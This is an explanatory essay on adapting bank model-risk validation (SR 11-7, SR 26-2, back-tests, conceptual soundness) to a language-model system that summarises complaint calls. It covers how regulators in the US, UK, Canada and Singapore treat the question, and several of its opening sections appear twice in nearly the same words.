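# Validating Generative AI with Bank Model-Risk Methods: Conceptual Soundness and Outcomes Analysis for Open-Ended Text

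## How banks validate a model

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. Validation is an independent check of whether a model performs as expected for its intended use and where it fails. Banks have a fairly settled way of validating models that produce numbers. They now also use systems that write free text, such as summaries, letters and answers to customers, and it is much less clear how to validate those. The older practice is the natural place to start because a bank's validators already know it.

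### Model risk and the 2011 guidance

Much of the practice goes back to April 2011, when two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance. Bankers call it SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The detail is in the attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (revised April 2026), keeps the same parts of validation but does not cover generative AI.

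In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data and assumptions into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused estimates. The regulators gave two main causes. The model may contain an error, which can enter anywhere from the choice of theory to the computer code, or the bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as applying a model built for car loans to small-business loans.

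Regulators wanted validation to be independent mostly because of incentives. People who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they may decide that the risk is low simply because the decisions look good for the bank. Developers know the model best, but they should not be the only judges of their own work. When a model fails, the whole bank bears the loss. The regulators therefore wanted validation, as a rule, to be done by people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the result. They were fairly flexible about how banks organised the work. Developers may run some of the tests, provided that an independent party reviews the work critically and adds its own tests.

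Regulators called the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by competent, objective people with the standing to get a model changed. That standing is easy to overlook, but even a competent, objective validator may achieve nothing if the head of lending can ignore the report. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for cases where a bank had changed a model, or its use, because of validation.

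They divided the work itself into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness is whether a model's design, assumptions, data and development evidence justify using it for its purpose. Validators read the documentation, question the choices in it, compare the design with alternatives and vary the inputs to see how the output moves.
- Outcomes analysis is the comparison of a model's outputs with the corresponding real-world outcomes. A back-test is the form of it that compares past predictions with what then happened, over a period that the developers did not use to build the model.
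- Ongoing monitoring is checking after release that a model still performs as expected when conditions change.

The regulators allowed a bank to use a model even when the bank lacked the data for one of these. But they wanted the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell senior management about them, and put other controls around the model's use.

### A credit scorecard

A hypothetical bank that makes personal loans uses a credit scorecard to predict, from each loan application, the probability that the borrower will default. Default here means falling ninety days behind on payments within a year.

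The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how developers build such a thing. They start with a sample of past borrowers whose behaviour they already know, and turn the records into characteristics, such as the share of available credit that a person has used. They then fit a logistic regression, an equation for the odds of default:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

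Here p is the probability of default, each x is a characteristic of the borrower, and each b is a coefficient that the fitting procedure estimates from the sample. If one characteristic is "has used more than 90% of available credit" and its coefficient is 0.7, the odds of default about double for a borrower to whom it applies, because e^0.7 is about 2. A 2% chance of default would become just under 4%. Developers usually convert the result into points, with more points for safer borrowers, so that a clerk could work out a score by addition.

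A validator begins with the choice of variables. Credit records can supply hundreds, but they overlap heavily, and a typical scorecard uses only eight to fifteen, each of which needs a justification. US lenders may not score on race, sex, religion, national origin or marital status. They may use age only in a statistically sound system that they revalidate periodically (Federal Reserve, 2010). Other variables are legal but doubtful. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a customer's location, which may correlate with default but have no causal role once the model includes income and credit history.

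The validator also checks the sample. A traditional rule of thumb in the Federal Reserve's credit-scoring report is that the sample should contain at least 1,500 defaults. At a 2% default rate, a random sample would need 75,000 loans to include that many, but developers often deliberately oversample defaulters and so need fewer loans. The borrowers in the sample should also resemble the people who will apply next year.

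A validator also checks the signs of the coefficients, and can write down the expected signs before looking at the estimates. Heavy use of available credit should raise the odds of default, so its coefficient should be positive. A long record of on-time payments should lower them. If an estimate has the wrong sign, there may be a coding error, too few defaults in the sample, or two characteristics so closely related that the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. Such a scorecard might still predict well on past data, but nobody would have a reason to expect the pattern to continue. I think that reason is the main thing conceptual soundness adds to a record of good predictions.

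## How banks validate a model

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. Validation is an independent check of whether a model performs as expected for its intended use and where it fails. Banks have a fairly settled way to validate models that produce numbers. They now also use systems that write free text, such as summaries, letters and answers to customers, and it is much less clear how to validate those. The older practice is the natural place to start because bank validators already know it.

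### Model risk and the 2011 guidance

Much of the practice goes back to April 2011, when two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), contains the detail. The Federal Reserve's revised *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) keeps the same parts of validation but excludes generative AI.

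The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC defines a model as a method that takes in data and assumptions, processes them with statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques, and produces a quantitative estimate. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused estimates. The guidance gives two main causes. The model may contain an error, which can enter anywhere from the choice of theory to the computer code. Or the bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose, for example by applying a model built for car loans to small-business loans.

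The regulators wanted validation done, as a rule, by people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the result. Their argument was mostly about incentives. People who use a model are less likely to question a result that works to their advantage, and they may decide that the risk is low simply because the decisions look good for the bank. Developers know the model best, but they should not be the only judges of their own work. When a model fails, the whole bank bears the loss. The regulators were fairly flexible about how banks organise validation. Developers may run some of the tests, provided that an independent party reviews the work critically and adds its own tests.

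The Federal Reserve and OCC called the underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by competent, objective people with the standing to get a model changed. Standing is easy to neglect, but even a competent, objective validator may achieve nothing if the head of lending can ignore the report. The regulators suggested looking for cases where a bank had changed a model, or its use, because of validation.

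They divided the work itself into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness is whether a model's design, assumptions, data and development evidence justify using it for its purpose. Validators read the documentation, question the choices in it, compare the design with alternatives and vary the inputs to see how the output moves.
- Outcomes analysis is the comparison of a model's outputs with the corresponding real-world outcomes. A back-test is the form of it that compares past predictions with what then happened, over a period that the developers did not use to build the model.
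- Ongoing monitoring is checking after release that a model still performs as expected when conditions change.

The regulators knew that a bank would sometimes lack the data for a back-test or some other check. The bank could still use the model, but they wanted it to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell senior management about them, and add other controls on its use.

### A credit scorecard

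A hypothetical bank makes personal loans. Its credit scorecard uses a loan application to predict the probability that the borrower will default, which here means falling ninety days behind on payments within a year.

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how developers build such a scorecard. They start with a sample of past borrowers whose behaviour they already know, and turn the records into characteristics, such as the share of available credit that a person has used. They then typically fit a logistic regression, an equation for the odds of default:

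log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, each x is a characteristic of the borrower, and each b is a coefficient that the developers estimate from the sample. Suppose one characteristic is "has used more than 90% of available credit" and its coefficient is 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, the odds of default double for a borrower with this characteristic, so a 2% chance of default becomes just under 4%. Developers usually convert the result into points, with more points for safer borrowers, so that a clerk could add them up to get a score.

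A validator begins by checking that each variable has a reason to be in the model. Credit records can supply hundreds of characteristics, but they overlap heavily, and a typical scorecard uses only eight to fifteen. US lenders may not score on race, sex, religion, national origin or marital status. They may use age only in a statistically sound system that they revalidate periodically (Federal Reserve, 2010). Other characteristics are legal but doubtful. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a customer's location, which may correlate with default but have no causal role once the model includes income and credit history.

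The validator also looks at the sample. According to the Federal Reserve's credit-scoring report, a traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 defaults. At a default rate of 2%, a random sample would need 75,000 loans to meet that, but developers often need fewer because they deliberately include a larger share of defaulters. The borrowers should also resemble the people who will apply next year.

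The validator next checks the signs of the coefficients, and can write down the expected sign of each before looking at the estimates. Heavy use of available credit should raise the odds of default, so its coefficient should be positive. A long record of on-time payments should lower them. A wrong sign may be due to a coding error, too few defaults in the sample, or two characteristics so closely related that the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. Such a scorecard might still predict well on past data, but nobody would have a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Providing such a reason is the main thing a review of conceptual soundness can add to a record of good predictions.

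Next, the validator tests the scorecard on loans that were not used to fit it. Suppose the developers have loans from 2021 and 2022. They can set some aside to check whether the equation works only on the loans it was fitted to. Because all the loans come from the same two years, this check cannot show whether the equation would still work if the economy changed. The validator needs out-of-time testing for that, using loans from a later year such as 2023.

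A common measure in these tests is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which describes how well the score separates defaulters from other borrowers. If 60% of defaulters but only 20% of other borrowers score below 600, the gap at 600 is 40 percentage points, and the statistic is the largest such gap at any score. Because it measures only ranking, a scorecard can do well on it and still put every probability of default at half its true value, which is one reason a back-test is also necessary.

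### The back-test

Suppose the bank made 10,000 loans and the scorecard gave each a 2% chance of default. The expected number of defaults is 200. If defaults are independent, the number follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14. A year later the bank counts 240 defaults, about 2.9 standard deviations above the expected number. If the 2% were right, a count this high would occur about three times in a thousand. A validator willing to reject a correct model 5% of the time would set the threshold at about 223 defaults, and so would reject this scorecard.

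The weak point is the assumption that borrowers default independently. They share an economy, so when a large employer closes or interest rates jump, many of them get into trouble together. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, measured the effect in simulations where each borrower's finances depended partly on a common factor, representing the economy, and partly on individual luck. They used a test designed to reject correct models 5% of the time. With 10,000 borrowers and a 5% correlation between their finances, it rejected correct models 27.5% of the time when the true default rate was 0.5%, and 36.8% when it was 5%.

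The same formula applies to the invented scorecard. With a correlation of 5%, there would be 240 or more defaults in over a quarter of all years even if the 2% forecast were correct, and the rejection threshold would rise from 223 to about 420. So changing one assumption, which the bank cannot easily check, makes an alarming result ordinary. Casellina and colleagues thought even eight years of data from European banks was too short a period to estimate the correlations.

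Their results on real loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 banks support the same conclusion. The ordinary test flagged 16.7% of the lending as having too low a predicted default rate. Correcting for correlation, both between borrowers and from one year to the next, reduced that figure to around 3%. One group of 9,493 borrowers had a predicted default rate of 1.54%, which implies about 146 defaults. The actual number was 166, just enough to fail the ordinary test, so a handful of companies caused about €29 billion of lending to fail.

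Correcting the test for correlation makes it less sensitive, however. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) found that tests that assume independence tend to fail sound models, while tests that allow for correlation catch only fairly obvious errors. It concluded that statistical tests alone are not enough to validate a rating system. In practice, a validator who sees 240 defaults looks for a cause. The validator might check whether the extra defaults all came through one broker or from one region, and whether a challenger, an alternative system run on the same inputs for comparison, also missed them.

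During the year before loan outcomes are known, the bank monitors earlier signs of trouble, such as missed first payments or a shift in applicants' incomes away from those in the original sample. It should also count overrides, the cases in which a loan officer sets the score aside. The Federal Reserve and OCC said that a high override rate is often a sign that a model needs revision.

### A complaint-call summariser

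Now suppose the same bank records its 50,000 complaint calls a month and uses software to transcribe them. Another system summarizes each transcript in a few sentences, covering what went wrong, what the customer wants, and what the bank's employee promised. Staff who settle the complaints work from the summary and seldom go back to the recording. If the summary omits a promised refund, the customer may well not get it.

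The summaries come from a language model, which is trained to predict the next token in a text. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the language model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the summary is finished.

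The software usually chooses each token by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the language model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, if the summary so far is "The agent promised a", the model might give "refund" 60%, "callback" 30% and "letter" 10%. At a temperature of 1, the software draws with those probabilities. At 0.5, "refund" rises to about 78% and "letter" falls to about 2%. At 2, "refund" drops to about 47%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the most probable token practically every time.

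The choice also affects all the text after it. Once "callback" is in the text, the language model predicts the rest of the sentence from there and may give a time for a call that nobody promised. Two runs on the same transcript can therefore differ in content as well as wording.

The application is the whole system that the bank deploys, made up of a language model and its prompt, retrieved documents, settings and filters. The prompt is the text the language model receives before it starts to write. Here it contains the bank's instructions ("summarise this call in under 120 words and list any promises") and the transcript. Retrieved documents are texts that the software looks up and adds to the prompt, such as the terms of the product the customer is complaining about. The settings include the temperature. The filters act on the finished summary, for example by removing card numbers.

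The distinction matters because the bank wrote the instructions and chose the documents, while an outside company trained the language model and may replace it with a newer version. The company trained the model on an enormous body of text, without complaint calls in mind. Changing one line of the instructions can also alter the summaries, even if the language model stays the same. A validator has to test the application because staff act on its output.

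Several features of the scorecard helped the validator. Developers built it for one task, from data that the bank could inspect. It has about a dozen coefficients, and an experienced lender can say whether each should be positive or negative. The same application form always gets the same score. Within a year, the bank knows whether each borrower has defaulted, and the answer is rarely disputed. Which of these features made validation possible, and how many does the summariser share?

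## Whether a text generator counts as a model

Before a bank asks how to validate the summariser, it has to settle whether its validation rules apply. In the US they currently don't, because regulators left generative AI out of their revised guidance of April 2026, which bankers call SR 26-2. Until then, banks had to decide for themselves whether such systems met the definition of a model. Regulators in some other countries use a slightly different definition and do apply their validation rules to generative AI.

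### Is a summary an estimate?

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation define a model as a complex quantitative method that is based on statistical, economic or financial theory and produces "quantitative estimates" from input data. The summariser meets most of this definition because it is complex, runs on statistics and takes in data. It probably doesn't matter that the data are words, because in 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC accepted wholly qualitative inputs, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature".

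A text generator is hard to classify as a model because of its output. An estimate is normally a figure for some quantity, and it can be too high or too low. The scorecard's 2% is such an estimate, and a back-test may suggest that the true rate was nearer 2.4%. A generated sentence such as "The customer was charged twice and the agent promised a refund" may be false or incomplete, but it isn't a figure that can be too high or too low.

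The usual reply is that the summary still rests on estimates, because the software drew every token from probabilities that the language model had computed. Staff then use the summary to decide what a customer gets. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), notes that in 2011 the regulators listed informing business decisions as one use of models. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a US trade group for retail banks, gave both sides in a footnote to a letter to the White House. It wrote that generative AI relies on quantitative methods and estimation, but that it is unclear whether the resulting text is itself a quantitative estimate.

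The reply is weaker than it looks, because the probabilities only estimate how the text is likely to continue. If "refund" gets 60% after the words "The agent promised a", that does not mean there is a 60% chance that the agent in the complaint promised a refund. Informing decisions can't be enough to make something a model either, since a clerk's handwritten note does that too.

A better version of the reply separates the language model from the application. The language model alone fits the definition fairly well, since it turns text into probabilities, but it is also the part that the bank did not build and knows least about. The application fits badly because it turns a transcript into a paragraph. Whether the system counts as a model therefore depends on where the bank draws the boundary.

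### Labels and inputs

Other uses of the same technology are harder to keep outside the definition. Suppose the application ends each summary with the label "low", "medium" or "high" for the risk that the customer will take the complaint to a regulator. The label works like an estimate, and the bank can check whether "high" complaints later reached a regulator more often than "low" ones. If a logistic regression with two cut-off points produced the labels, few validators would hesitate to call it a model. SR 26-2 covers the regression but not the language model only because it excludes generative AI, even though staff see the same labels and use them in the same way.

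Suppose the bank adds the characteristic "has told the bank about a loss of income" to its credit scorecard and has the application fill it in from recorded calls. If the characteristic's coefficient is as large as the one for heavy use of credit, one misread call can nearly double a borrower's predicted chance of default, which may be enough for the bank to refuse credit. The scorecard is a model under any definition, and the US agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. The scorecard's validators must therefore check the application's answers, whether or not the application itself counts as a model.

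Some auditors already trace data from generative tools through credit models and into the bank's reserves for loan losses, according to an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026). The boundary between generative tools and traditional models can also blur when one system contains both. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a paper by a consulting firm that sells model-risk services, notes that agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, often have traditional models inside them.

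### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC announced it in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and at the same time withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a handbook booklet on model risk. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the OCC had made clear in that booklet that AI tools might fall under the 2011 guidance.

The new definition is narrower than the old one. The agencies added the word "complex" and removed "mathematical" from the list of theories. They also excluded simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to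 unsafe practices.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, and the only reason the agencies give is that these models "are novel and rapidly evolving". For any tool the guidance does not cover, they expect each bank to determine the controls through its own risk management and governance practices. A bank therefore still has to decide how to control these models, but the agencies give it no help in doing so.

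In the April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. In July, CRA still described the request as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

Even without the footnote, the summariser might have received little attention. The agencies want the amount of checking to depend on a model's materiality, meaning its purpose and how much its output affects the bank's business. They also define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. Suppose 1% of the 50,000 monthly summaries omit a promised refund of $40, and the customers never get the money. Those 500 customers would lose $20,000 a month in total, which a large bank could reasonably call immaterial. CRA warns against reading the definition so narrowly,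 because failures in areas such as fair lending often lead to legal trouble first and financial loss later. The same could well be true of broken promises to customers who are already complaining.

CRA thinks the agencies have become stricter about models that banks buy from vendors, while Sullivan & Cromwell thinks they have become more lenient. Sullivan & Cromwell's reading seems closer to the text. The agencies still want a bank to understand a vendor's model, including its conceptual soundness and the data behind it. But they accept that the vendor may withhold code, data or methodology, and they no longer explicitly ask for a contingency plan.

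### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC returned to the subject with Bulletin 2026-54, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), and a framework for its bank examiners. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the OCC, following a recent executive order, uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called AI, along with their potential. The term therefore covers a complaint summariser, as well as the system the OCC used to help prepare the framework before a person edited and approved it.

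The framework is an aid to examiners and creates no new requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's overview, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework is still the nearest thing to federal guidance on validating a summariser. The OCC explains that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other kinds of AI.

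The framework has sixteen components, one of which extends model risk management to these systems. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), certain model-risk principles "may be instructive" for development, validation and monitoring. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the use, based on the potential consequences, the rate of change, the system's non-determinism and the bank's reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. Non-determinism means that the same input can produce different outputs, as happens when software samples each token.

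A validator could take this to mean running each test transcript through the summariser several times, and repeating the tests whenever the vendor changes the language model. But a bank could also use the same wording to justify less checking. If the vendor updates the language model every few weeks, the bank might argue that an independent review each time is impractical, and the OCC allows the degree of independence to vary.

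The OCC groups the components on testing and on "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" under assurance, meaning evidence that controls keep working. According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The OCC says that uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation. It suggests classifying risk by consequences, by how much authority to act the bank has given the system and by how closely people supervise it. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

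This dividing line is better than the April footnote's because the "high" label on a complaint would get much the same treatment whether a regression or a language model produced it.

The weak point is human supervision. An employee reads every summary before acting on it, an arrangement the OCC calls "human-in-the-loop", so the summariser would probably look fairly safe on paper. But the bank's staff seldom go back to the recording, and nobody can notice a missing promise from the summary alone. An examiner would need to ask what the employee can compare the summary with.

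### The UK, Canada and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, also defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical or similar techniques to input data. But under its rules, in force since May 2024, the output "can be quantitative or qualitative", so the summariser meets the definition whether or not its text counts as an estimate.

Several respondents to the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) consultation asked why its definition of a model was broader than the American one. The PRA replied in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) that it wanted to include recommendation systems and other machine learning with qualitative output. It had also asked whether its principles were enough to manage the risks of AI, and the 11 respondents who answered broadly agreed that they were. This is only weak evidence about text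 generators, because the consultation dates from 2022 and the PRA's own examples were systems that recommend content or products.

The UK rules cover a wide range of models but apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. A smaller British bank could use the same summariser without being subject to them, although the PRA expects every firm to manage the risks of its models. For a large British bank, the rules extend to overseas branches and subsidiaries, so its New York subsidiary would have to treat the summariser as a model while an American competitor would not.

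Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), goes further. By CRA's account, its Guideline E-23 treats essentially any algorithm that processes data into an output as a model, including AI whose workings nobody can inspect. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) instead wrote guidance about AI itself, which CRA describes as built on inventories, assessments of materiality, fairness and explainability. A bank in Singapore therefore has less need to decide whether a summary is an estimate.

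A broad definition does not make validation easier. The PRA, for example, accepts that vendors may withhold proprietary information, but it still expects a bank to have enough documentation to validate its own use of a vendor's model. A British bank that buys a language model has to decide how much documentation is enough.

### Prudence or a gap

In the US, the exclusion changed less in practice than one might expect. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026) that most banks had already skipped validation for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and other generative systems by classing them as productivity tools. However, at least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such systems by default while the 2011 guidance was still in force.

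The case for the exclusion is mostly about speed. American Banker's June piece argues that the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework, and that validation before launch is nearly impossible when vendors keep updating their models and employees keep finding new uses for them. It also points to the risk of not using AI, since criminals can attack a bank with tools that find software flaws without waiting for validation. CRA argues more modestly that telling banks "the same principles apply" would have given them little practical help. On this view, it was sensible to gather evidence first.

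Critics accept much of this. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the agencies for removing a framework that did not fit and putting nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask a bank how it monitors and tests generative AI and who challenges the results, and the bank will have to defend its answers without knowing what would have been acceptable.

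Examiners seem to be asking banks about AI. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. Some state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' direction on agentic AI, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

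In its 2025 letter, the Consumer Bankers Association asked regulators to clarify which uses of AI counted as models and to confirm that the lowest-risk ones did not need independent review. It still considered the 2011 guidance a good foundation. The agencies instead excluded every generative system, whatever a bank uses it for, so they did not have to say which uses deserve serious checking.

Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model-risk executive at Citi, wants banks to classify both generative systems and the applications built on them as models, and to validate them before use. An unnamed head of AI at another bank replies in Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model such as the one behind Copilot). Sharma concedes that traditional validation is hard here and that validation would be less exhaustive than for ordinary models. He bases the proposal on tests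 whose results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked. The objection is mainly about the language model, though, and a bank can still compare its own summaries with its own recordings even if it knows little about how the vendor trained the system.

The speed of change is a good reason to leave the methods of validation open, but a much weaker reason to leave open who does the validating. At the invented bank, the head of complaints may want the summariser because it saves staff time, which would make them a poor judge of whether it works. The regulators' 2011 argument for independence was about this kind of incentive, and it applies to text as much as to numbers. A US bank can still choose to class the summariser as a model, and an independent validator would then have to work out how to validate it.

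## Conceptual soundness: what can and cannot be justified about a language model

A validator would normally start with the summariser's design. In the covering letter to the 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve asked for "sound design, theory, and logic underlying the model". Regulators have since become less strict about theory. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that for some models, interpretability measures, which show how inputs affect outputs, or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. A bank can take the same approach with the summariser, although SR 26-2 does not cover it.

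### Five demands

Conceptual soundness covers several things, and the summariser does much better on some than on others. Grant Thornton's *How to keep your models conceptually sound*, a guide from an accounting firm, lists eight elements from the 2011 guidance, including purpose, theory, choice of variables and management judgment. They come down to roughly five demands:

- a reason to expect the method to suit the task
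- data that are relevant and of good enough quality
- assumptions that the developers have written down
- design choices that the developers can explain
- development evidence, meaning records of the tests they ran and the alternatives they tried

The scorecard can meet all five. Default within a year is a yes-or-no event, and logistic regression is a standard way to estimate the chance of one. The bank holds the loan records, so it can check them for missing incomes or impossible credit scores, as Sudjianto and Zhang recommend. A validator can also test the equation's assumption, in the earlier example, that heavy use of credit doubles the odds of default for every borrower. If heavy use triples the odds for new customers and barely changes them for long-standing ones, the developers need to add a term for the combination of credit use and time as a customer. They should also be able to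 explain smaller choices, such as why they put missing incomes in a separate category instead of filling in an average. For development evidence, Sudjianto and Zhang suggest rebuilding the model on different samples of the data to see whether the results hold.

The method and the data are the hardest parts of the summariser to justify. The bank has no theory of why a language model should write a faithful summary, and it cannot inspect the text the vendor trained the model on. The assumptions are easier because the bank can write them down and check each one. For example, it assumes that the transcription is accurate, that agents make their promises aloud and not by email, and that 120 words are enough for everything important. The bank can also explain its own instructions and settings and keep records of its trials, but the vendor did most of the development and holds most of the evidence.

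### The argument that a language model cannot pass

The pessimistic argument concludes that a bank cannot show that a language model is conceptually sound. Its four premises are that next-word training gives no theory of the task, that the training data are vast and mostly undisclosed, that the vendor did not build the model for the bank's use, and that the vendor controls the evidence. Each premise is partly true, but some face much stronger objections than others.

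Training compares the language model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the language model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.51 for a probability of 60% and 2.30 for a probability of 10%. The training software adjusts the language model to reduce the average penalty. Developers usually fit a logistic regression by minimising the same penalty, with p as the probability the equation gave to what the borrower actually did. The important difference is what each model is trained to predict. The scorecard predicts default, which is what the bank wants to know, but the language model predicts wording, and a summary made of very probable wording can still omit the refund.

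After next-word training, vendors usually train a language model further on instructions paired with good answers, and on people's ratings of its answers. These examples often include summaries, so the vendor has probably trained the model to summarise. This helps justify using the model for summaries, but the bank seldom knows which qualities the raters rewarded. If they skimmed the source texts, they may have preferred fluent summaries to complete ones.

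A better objection is that other machine learning models lack theory too. Many banks detect fraud with boosted trees, which add up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, and the software doesn't use a theory of fraud to choose which trees to build. Validators rely on explanation tools and on comparisons with simpler models. Sudjianto and Zhang warn that explanations computed after a model is built are approximations and may be inaccurate. They would rather restrict the model so that people can read it directly, for instance by allowing only the effects of single variables and pairs of variables. Still, if a bank may use a fraud model without a theory of fraud, it seems unfair to demand a theory of summaries before it may use a language model to write them.

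That objection is a good answer to the demand for a theory, but there is still a reason to expect a fraud model to work. Its developers trained it on actual frauds, and next month's frauds will probably look much like last month's. There is no similar reason to expect the summariser to work unless somebody trained it on complaint calls with carefully checked summaries. The bank also cannot restrict the structure of a purchased language model enough for people to understand how it works. Benchmarking is easier to apply to a language model, but it shows only which of two systems does better on the chosen calls.

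The best evidence on the training data comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 AI companies out of 100 for what they disclosed. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and the list of companies. Even so, 40 is low, and the group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36.

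But IBM scored 95, so the secrecy is at least partly a choice. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank could make disclosure a condition of purchase, but it would have fewer language models to choose from and might have to accept worse summaries.

Even with a complete list of IBM's sources, a validator could not check them the way one checks 75,000 loans, because there is too much data. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the US bank Wells Fargo but not on its behalf, calls it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of training data that runs to petabytes, or millions of gigabytes.

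It is less clear how much this matters for summaries. The scorecard's data determine every coefficient, whereas everything a summary needs should be in the transcript. Training only has to teach the language model to read and write, so there is good reason to worry less about a summariser than about a system that answers questions from memory. But if complaint calls in the training data usually end with a refund, the language model may add a refund to the summary of a call that ended without one. It may also misread callers who mix English with a language that was rare in training. Wan and colleagues score companies on whether they disclose the mix of languages, which would help the bank only with the second problem.

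The weakest premise is that the vendor did not build the language model for this use. The regulators' warning about using a model for the wrong purpose hardly applies here, because the vendor of a general-purpose language model intends it for nearly everything. Bhattacharyya and colleagues regard this versatility as a risk, because staff can use the same tool in ways nobody approved. It can also be an advantage. A summariser trained only on 5,000 of the bank's old calls might fail on a product launched last week, while a general language model has at least processed a wide variety of conversations. The bank still lacks a statement of purpose, which it can write itself.

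A vendor's control of the evidence is harder to get around. Under the 2011 guidance, as quoted by GARP (2015), a professional body for risk managers, banks should require vendors to provide evidence about a product's components, design and intended use. Under the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), banks may also require test results and documented limitations. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their language models, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None of the companies they studied adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so even a very good score is hard to interpret.

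Banks have used credit scores for decades without seeing the vendors' formulas. But a credit score ranks borrowers by risk, and a bank can compare the ranking with its own defaults within a year or so. A bank can also download a language model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are public. This gives the bank control over the version, since the vendor cannot change it without the bank's knowledge, but little more information about how the vendor developed it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential companies that release weights, averaged only 30 in the index.

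A bank cannot justify a language model the way it justifies a scorecard, mainly because the vendor trained the model for a different target and holds the evidence. The bank may still be able to justify some things about the summariser.

### Six reviews from Wells Fargo

Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed six reviews of conceptual soundness that a validator could carry out instead. One of their examples was a system that summarises complaint calls. They did not report results from applying the reviews.

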